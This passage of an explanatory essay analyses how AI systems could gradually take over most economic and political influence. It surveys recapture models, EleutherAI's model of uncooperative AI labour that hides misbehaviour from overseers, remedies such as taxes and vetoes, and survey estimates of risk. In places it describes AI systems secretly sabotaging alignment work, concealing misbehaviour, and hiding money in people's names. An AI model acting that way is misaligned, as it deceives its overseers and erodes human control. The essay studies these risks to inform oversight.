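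In both versions, people who start recapturing influence late end up with the same share as people who start early. Timing matters if recapture weakens faster than the human share does. Suppose recapture starts at 20% a year but falls with the square of the human share, so that halving the share cuts recapture to a quarter. The AI share then shrinks as long as it is below half, but grows towards 100% if something pushes it past half, perhaps a war or a rush for resources in space.

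### Could people deal with problems as they appear?

Tom Davidson thinks people would probably notice the shift and be able to reverse it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he says that an AI takeover or a coup might be unstoppable by the time it was obvious. But if people lost influence gradually, they could see what was going wrong and use powerful AI to help fix it. He suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until then.

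Davidson accepts that most citizens might lose their influence, but he doesn't see why their leaders would too. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If alignment were solved, these people could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a different course. Davidson guesses that outcomes where all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

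This estimate is a comparison, so it doesn't measure how likely near-total disempowerment is. It is also compatible with the compounding argument, which usually assumes that some AI systems are at least slightly misaligned. Davidson replies that slight misalignment might not last. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they were well enough aligned to help, they would probably make their successors better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the threat would be an ordinary AI takeover. But people might fail to notice the problem, or choose not to make their AI systems truthful.

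Davidson also thinks that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If the AI did what people wanted and they could take the decisions back, people's influence would grow. A permanent handover is riskier, because people couldn't undo it if they had misjudged the AI's goals.

Davidson also makes a good case that people could fail to take back influence because most of them would no longer want to. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build AI, and people who use slightly misaligned systems get ahead. They adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is entitled to the resources, while others stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. Those who still want the truth start fewer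 AI companies, so their share of influence shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he expected.

Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss but ignore feedback that would slow it, especially organised resistance. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke the machines that threatened their jobs, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the American film and television writers' union went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better at organising than earlier workers, because many are highly skilled. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough upheaval to change how companies develop it, or stop them from developing it.

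Resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but it prevents a near-total loss only if it returns enough influence to them. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. The screenwriters had a strong position because studios still needed them, so their strike is weaker evidence about what workers could achieve once employers no longer needed them. Jedlička also admits that a government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them.

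He further objects that AI will spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global. Differences between countries might protect people in some places without changing the global result much. Suppose the world consists of two equal blocs, AI systems start with 1% of influence in each, and only the first bloc takes all of that influence back. If AI-held influence in the second bloc grows 10 percentage points a year faster than human influence anywhere, AI systems reach 99% of the world's influence after about 99 years, compared with 92 if neither bloc takes any back. To prevent this, the first bloc would have to restrain AI systems abroad as well as at home.

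### Would people see the problem in time?

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has modelled one way that correction could weaken. The model covers only the AI labour used to build more AI. In the model, cooperative labour helps make future systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee. Some cooperative labour produces uncooperative systems by accident. People and cooperative systems look for misbehaviour and fix it, while uncooperative systems find ways to hide it. The more uncooperative labour there is, the worse people become at detecting it.

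Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative labour rises from 5% of the total to about 25% and stays there. Somewhat worse assumptions lead to a complete takeover. EleutherAI considers anything above 10% high-risk. The share would stay below that level with about three times as much monitoring relative to investment in AI development, or if known problems were fixed about six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixes can't push the share much below 8%, because problems have to be found first.

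In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour was also a useful but unreliable warning sign. About 35% of the simulated futures ended well. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI came to contribute as much as people to AI development, the chance of a good outcome was 60%, compared with 29% if it was higher. But every good future had a bad counterpart in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its path in the good future indefinitely.

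There is already some evidence that problems go unnoticed at first. EleutherAI found from Anthropic's published model reports that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same model than older ones did.

Several of the model's most important numbers are educated guesses. It assumes that all misbehaviour tends to produce more misbehaviour in future systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth did, uncooperative labour would end up at about 1.5% of the total. The model also assumes that policy never changes, which rules out the response that Davidson expects. EleutherAI didn't design it to measure gradual disempowerment, so its 25% isn't a forecast of AI's share of influence. Its most relevant lesson is that recapture could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it.

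Governments might also see a problem and do nothing because something more dramatic is happening. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI systems that compete for attention will push governments towards visible emergencies and away from slow, structural risks. An economist who can forecast a financial crisis might leave an agency that keeps interrupting the work to deal with the latest scandal. With fewer experts, the agency relies more on AI, and its remaining staff get less practice at judging what the AI recommends. Eventually it can't afford to rebuild the expertise it has lost.

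Sahoo's model assumes that human capacity to challenge AI decisions falls by up to 8% a year because of delegation, and by another 9% if people don't use it. If both losses were at their highest, capacity would halve in less than four years. In his simulations, it falls past the point of recovery after about 18 years. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

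These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo bases the rates of loss on studies of human skills and organisations, such as companies that outsourced their work, not on governments run by AI. In his main equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, so he partly assumes that the loss is irreversible. Governments have rebuilt neglected capacities before, as Britain did when it rearmed in the 1930s. But Britain had a visible enemy, and Sahoo's argument is about threats that never become that obvious.

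Better statistics would make a gradual shift easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Officials could use these figures to see where people might be losing influence, but they would still have to find out whether the AI was serving its owners.

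### Which remedies would work?

A remedy can help people keep their share of influence by increasing recapture or narrowing the growth gap. Some popular proposals would do little to achieve either.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. If the tax was 10%, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. Cloud computing companies would check the number of tokens. The tax would apply where people used the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive some of the money.

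The tax would cover only final consumption, so a person who paid for a chatbot would be taxed, but the furniture company's purchasing system would be exempt. It would therefore take almost nothing from AI-held funds. It could still help people indirectly by paying for public services as income from wage taxes fell. A government that depended on this tax would also have some reason to ensure its citizens could afford to use AI. Irwin and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to an economy where people are still the main consumers, and leave aside a later economy where AI systems consume resources too, the case that matters most for the compounding argument.

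The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose could also be hard to enforce. Companies might run AI models on their own computers to avoid it, or move to countries with lower taxes. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and an agreement among countries willing to adopt the tax together.

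A tax on AI-held wealth would increase recapture directly, but only if governments could find the wealth. The average tax rate would matter less than whether some funds could escape it indefinitely. If a government took 20% a year from every AI-held fund it could identify but missed a quarter of the money, it would at first recover 15% of AI-held wealth a year, more than enough to offset a growth gap of 10 points. But the hidden funds would keep compounding untaxed, so the tax would delay the point where AI systems hold 99% of wealth by only about 14 years.

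Rules against AI systems owning property would have the same weakness. They would stop a system from openly building a fortune, but not from hiding money in somebody else's name. The rules might work better alongside the identifiable human owners that Arbel and colleagues propose, but those owners would still need to know when to withdraw the assets.

Revocable authority means that people can overrule, replace or switch off an AI system and can bear the consequences. The furniture company would have this option if it kept a few human buyers. Sahoo also proposes budgets that emergencies can't consume, and a rule that people must deliberate over some important decisions themselves. He accepts that this would be slower and waste resources.

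Such safeguards can backfire if they slow human growth too much. Suppose recapture is 1% a year and the growth gap is 10 points, so the AI share is heading for 90%. A new oversight rule raises recapture to 3% but also widens the gap to 12 points, because only people obey it. The AI share would then settle at 75%, so the rule is worthwhile. If the rule raised recapture only to 1.2%, with the same 12-point gap, it would slow human growth and the AI share would still reach 90%.

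Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. But a stopgap might be enough if the growth lead eventually faded, or if people used the time to learn how to align AI systems reliably.

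## How much does it matter whether people keep a small share or none?

If taxes, audits and bans only slow the shift, people might still keep a small share of all influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe two conditions people could end up in, and a 1% share is compatible with either. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or become richer while their say in the economy shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy.

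### Ten times as rich, with 1% of the total

Suppose people own all the world's resources today, the total grows 1,000-fold, and people keep 1% of it. They then own ten times as much as the whole world contains now. If the population hasn't changed, the average person is ten times as rich. (Most people could still have nothing, if a few owners who kept pace with AI held the entire 1%.)

If rapid economic growth kept raising living standards, people might not notice that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that eventually consists almost entirely of building computers and running calculations that nobody understands, for goals that don't matter to people. They consider this an enormous loss even if everyone lives at least as well as today, because people could no longer direct the economy towards goals they chose.

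They compare human culture in such a world to Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, and links between tribes are stronger. Yet these cultures are marginal in the countries around them. The comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because Indigenous peoples lost a great many lives and most of their land before reaching this position, rather than just standing still while others grew.

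### How richer people could run short of land

Growth can multiply some things much more easily than others. AI might make films, medicines and legal advice almost free, but it can't make much more land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford even necessities.

How bad it would be to have only a small share of income depends on what people are willing to give up for necessities. Suppose everyone rents farmland at auction, so each side gets land in proportion to what it spends. If people have 1% of all income and spend the same fraction of it on farmland as AI systems do, they get 1% of the farmland. At today's yields and diets, that would feed about 80 million people. If people instead spend half their income on farmland and AI systems spend only 1% of theirs, people get about a third of the farmland.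 They might also need far less land if cheap energy let them grow food indoors.

People who already own land are in a much better position, since they don't have to outbid anyone, and rising prices make them richer. But they could still lose it, even if nobody breaks the law or uses force, if they can't afford the taxes. Suppose a family earns $100,000 a year and owns a farm worth $1 million, on which it pays a 1% property tax. If the family's income rises tenfold and the price of land rises a hundredfold, the annual tax bill is $1 million, its entire income. It could sell the farm for $100 million, but it would need somewhere to live, and other land would be expensive too.

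Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need, because people would account for so little of demand. This seems less likely than a shortage of land. Companies already serve groups that make up far less than 1% of world demand, and people in this example would have ten times today's total wealth to spend on pumps, fertiliser and hospitals. The danger would be greater if those things needed the same scarce energy and materials that AI systems were buying.

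### What would it cost to leave people enough?

Sustaining humanity could take only a tiny fraction of the resources of AI systems that had expanded into space. Systems that collected the rest of the Sun's energy could leave the Earth its sunlight and give up less than a billionth of their supply. Even a slight concern for people would be enough to justify leaving it.

But even if leaving people a small share would take very few resources, AI systems would do it only if they had some reason to. People have wiped out species that would have been easy to save, usually because they wanted the land for something else. Bales discusses Yudkowsky's more extreme worry that an AI with insatiable goals would have a use for the atoms in people's bodies. Bales thinks it is far from established that AI systems would have such goals, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. He also points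 out that many systems with modest needs could together do similar damage, as locusts can strip a field although each eats very little.

AI systems would also give up much more by leaving people a share before the systems expand beyond the Earth. If they hold 99% of the resources here and people hold the other 1%, taking that 1% would increase the systems' holdings by about 1%. By itself, that isn't much of a competitive advantage, since systems whose holdings grow 13% a year would gain as much in a month without taking anything. So competition would threaten people's remaining share mainly where it included something growth couldn't replace, such as the best site for a power station.

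People with a small share would also depend on laws that others could change. Optimists can point out that this is already true of everyone. Any one person is far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, but most people don't expect their neighbours to seize their home. Retired people do little paid work and still live on savings, pensions and property that the law protects.

These precedents fit weak individuals better than a weak species. Workers respect the property of retired people partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and retired people can vote. AI systems might have no similar reason to include people in their property laws. Chimpanzees couldn't keep people out of their forests, because they had no way to enforce a claim and people didn't need their agreement. Humans would at least begin with courts, contracts and legal title to nearly everything, and AI systems that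 relied on the same courts to settle their own disputes might find it risky to deny people the same protection. It is hard to judge how long that would protect people, because nobody has seen a legal system last thousands of years after the group that wrote it lost power.

### Majorities, vetoes and treaties

The same share can give people very different amounts of power. Suppose an assembly distributes votes by wealth and passes laws by simple majority. People have 1% of the votes, and two rival AI blocs have 49.5% each. Any two of the three can pass a law together, but none can alone, so people have as much voting power as either bloc. If a few AI systems switch sides and the split between the blocs becomes 51% to 48%, the larger bloc can pass laws alone, and people's 1% gives them no voting power.

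In the first assembly, people could offer their votes to whichever bloc promised to guarantee their land. In the second, people would have no more say with 30% of the votes than with 1%, if the 51% bloc held together. The share formula can't distinguish these cases. It also can't show that, if all the AI systems voted together, people would lose more by falling from 51% to 49% than by falling from 49% to 10%.

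A veto can make a small share much safer. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output but can block any substantive resolution of the United Nations Security Council. It gained this veto in 1945, when it was more powerful, and has kept it through decades of relative decline. People might secure a veto over changes to property law while they still held most of the influence. This would let them protect their remaining share, though it wouldn't help them regain any they had lost.

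Formal rights have often failed to protect the weaker side when the stronger side wanted something badly enough. The United States signed treaties that guaranteed land to Indigenous nations and later broke many of them. A guarantee is more reliable if the weaker side can punish the stronger side for breaking it, either by withholding something the stronger side needs or by force.

### Earth for people, the galaxy for AI

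Bales considers a case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. People run their own affairs and live well but have no say in nearly everything else that happens.

He gives two reasons AI systems might leave people the Earth. They might have galaxy-scale ambitions but also care at least a little about human flourishing and autonomy. Or people might have very destructive weapons that would survive a first attack, so that taking the Earth wouldn't be worth the risk of retaliation.

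The second reason depends on what human weapons can reach. Suppose AI systems control 1,000 times the Earth's resources, and attacking people would carry a 1% chance of losing half their resources. They would lose about 0.5% of their resources on average and gain only 0.1%, so attacking would be a mistake. If they later spread to a million stars and human weapons could reach only one, retaliation could destroy very little of what they had, but the Earth would also be worth very little to them. Deterrence would therefore matter most while AI systems were still concentrated near the Earth, and people would have to keep the systems from disabling the weapons during that period.

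By Bales's definition, people in the galaxy case are largely disenfranchised, but not dominated or incapacitated. He leaves somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because people can still build a flourishing civilisation. He thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from how bad the outcome is. The worse it is for people to have no say beyond the Earth, the more reasonable it is to call them disempowered.

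He offers three considerations without settling the matter. The first is whether someone is judging the situation before the AI systems exist, when people can still decide whether to create them, or afterwards. If the systems have moral status and greatly outnumber people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence in a shared society, but it wouldn't follow that people should want to create that society. The other two considerations are whether the AI civilisation would be morally desirable, and whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it always demands more resources for good ends if more are available.

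The case would be easier to classify under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, which counts people who have permanently lost their influence over civilisation as disempowered even if they are prosperous. The definition still leaves some doubt about what counts as one civilisation. Two societies that never affect each other don't need to make decisions together, but people would badly need a say if AI systems could decide how much sunlight reached the Earth.

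### Would a peaceful decline be so bad?

Some people argue that AI systems should be allowed to overtake humanity, provided this happens peacefully. They draw a different lesson from the European aristocracy than Millidge does in his dispute about owning capital. Aristocrats might have kept their relative power for longer by delaying the Industrial Revolution a few decades, but few people now think it was a tragedy that they lost control of Europe. Many aristocrats gained from industry, and some became industrialists themselves. Industrial development also eventually made most people outside the aristocracy better off.

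On this view, people who try to keep control for humanity are making the same mistake as a selfish aristocrat. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. If so, denying a mind power because it runs on silicon rather than neurons could be as unjustified as denying a person power because they lack noble ancestry. Similarly, parents generally don't think it is a disaster when their children grow up, pursue different goals and come to run the world.

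The argument makes a persuasive case that losing relative power is not bad in itself. Someone who objects to any fall in humanity's share has to explain why it would be bad for people to become richer, safer and freer while someone else became richer still. The argument also doesn't depend on assuming that one side's gain is the other's loss.

The analogy is weaker as a prediction of what AI systems would do with their power. The people who replaced the aristocrats also needed food, loved their children and disliked pain, so a world arranged to suit them still suited aristocrats fairly well. An AI system might need none of the things that make the Earth habitable. If AI systems have no experiences, their civilisation could fill the galaxy without benefiting anyone in it.

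In his 2014 post, Christiano acknowledged the appeal of the cosmopolitan view that machine intelligences have a right to determine their own future, but pointed out that this view is itself a human preference. He thought it unwise to expect machines to share it automatically, any more than bacteria or corporations do. A person who gives up power out of respect for other minds might be giving it to minds that have no such respect.

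His reply shows that whoever favours a peaceful handover needs evidence about the particular systems that would receive the power, but not that AI systems would be worse than people. Parents have some evidence of this kind about their children, who share their biology and spend years in their care. Defenders of a handover could also get some of what they want by waiting, because people who keep control can share it later, once they know more about AI systems' minds. Waiting does harm if AI systems already have interests that people are ignoring, but it is usually easier to give power away than to get it back.

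### How much value is in the first 1%?

Whether it is a disaster to keep only 1% depends on how quickly additional resources stop being worth much.

In the table, total resources have grown 1,000-fold, and value includes only what people can do with their own share. R is that share measured in multiples of today's total, so R is 10 if people keep 1% and 1,000 if they keep everything. If they keep nothing, the value is zero in every row.

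| How value depends on resources | Value if people keep 1% | Value if people keep everything | Fraction of the possible value that 1% secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: R | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Rises more slowly: √R | 3.2 | 31.6 | 10% |
| Levels off: R/(R + 1) | 0.909 | 0.999 | 91% |

If value levels off as humanity's share grows, the difference between keeping nothing and keeping 1% matters about ten times as much as the difference between keeping 1% and keeping everything. This view might suit someone who mainly wants people to have long, healthy and interesting lives, since ten times today's wealth could pay for most of that. Such a person should care a great deal about secure property and very little about humanity's exact share.

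If value rises in proportion to resources, the first 1% of resources matters no more than any other 1%. Someone who thinks the best future contains as many happy people as possible might see it this way, because twice the resources could support twice as many people. In the galaxy case, they would regard nearly all of the possible value as lost, even if everyone on Earth were delighted. This is roughly what Bales means by asking whether morality is insatiable.

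The table also assumes that whatever AI systems do with the rest is worthless, which defenders of a peaceful decline dispute. Suppose value rises in proportion to resources, and each unit that AI systems control produces half as much value as a unit that people control. If people keep 1%, the world has 50.5% of its possible value. If AI systems use resources as well as people would, nothing is lost. If they use those resources to create suffering, the total could be below zero however well people live on their 1%.

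So two people could agree about every growth rate and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe, because they disagree about whether 1% is plenty or almost nothing, and about whether AI systems would use the rest well or waste it.

### What published probabilities count

None of the best-known estimates of AI risk isolates the compounding route. Most combine it with other routes, and some leave it out.

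In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern only systems that seek power in ways people didn't intend. That might include a system that quietly saved its rents for decades, but not a gradual loss of human influence in which no system sought power.

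AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a broader question. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question from the 2023 survey, about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

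Researchers answered the next round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

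These figures show that many researchers take the worst outcomes seriously, but they don't show how many expect people to survive without power. Someone who answered 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Respondents also had to decide which kinds of disempowerment were as bad as extinction. Two researchers who both expected the galaxy case could have given very different answers if one considered it a catastrophe and the other considered it a fairly good outcome.

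Wording can shift the forecasts in these surveys by decades. When AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was 2042. When it asked the same about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2098. The survey team aren't sure why the dates are so far apart. About a tenth of the people they invited responded, and they think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

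The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question to the audience at a Harvard event. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend and their question added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded.

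Estimates of extinction alone are even less informative about people's share of influence. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes recorded interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't a representative sample. These estimates also don't count a world in which everyone survives with 1% of the influence.

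The same is true of forecasts that count deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Their forecasts implied about five times as much risk if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly, because society would have less time to adapt. But compounding could disempower people completely without killing anyone, so these forecasts may not cover it. Davidson's guess does concern lost power, but it only compares gradual disempowerment with other outcomes.

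Any estimate for the compounding route based on AI Impacts' median of 10% would depend almost entirely on the assumptions. If a third of that 10% was for disempowerment without extinction, and a tenth of that third came from compounding, the route would have a probability of about 0.3%. If the fractions were two-thirds and a half, it would be about 3.3%. The survey provides no reason to prefer either pair of fractions.
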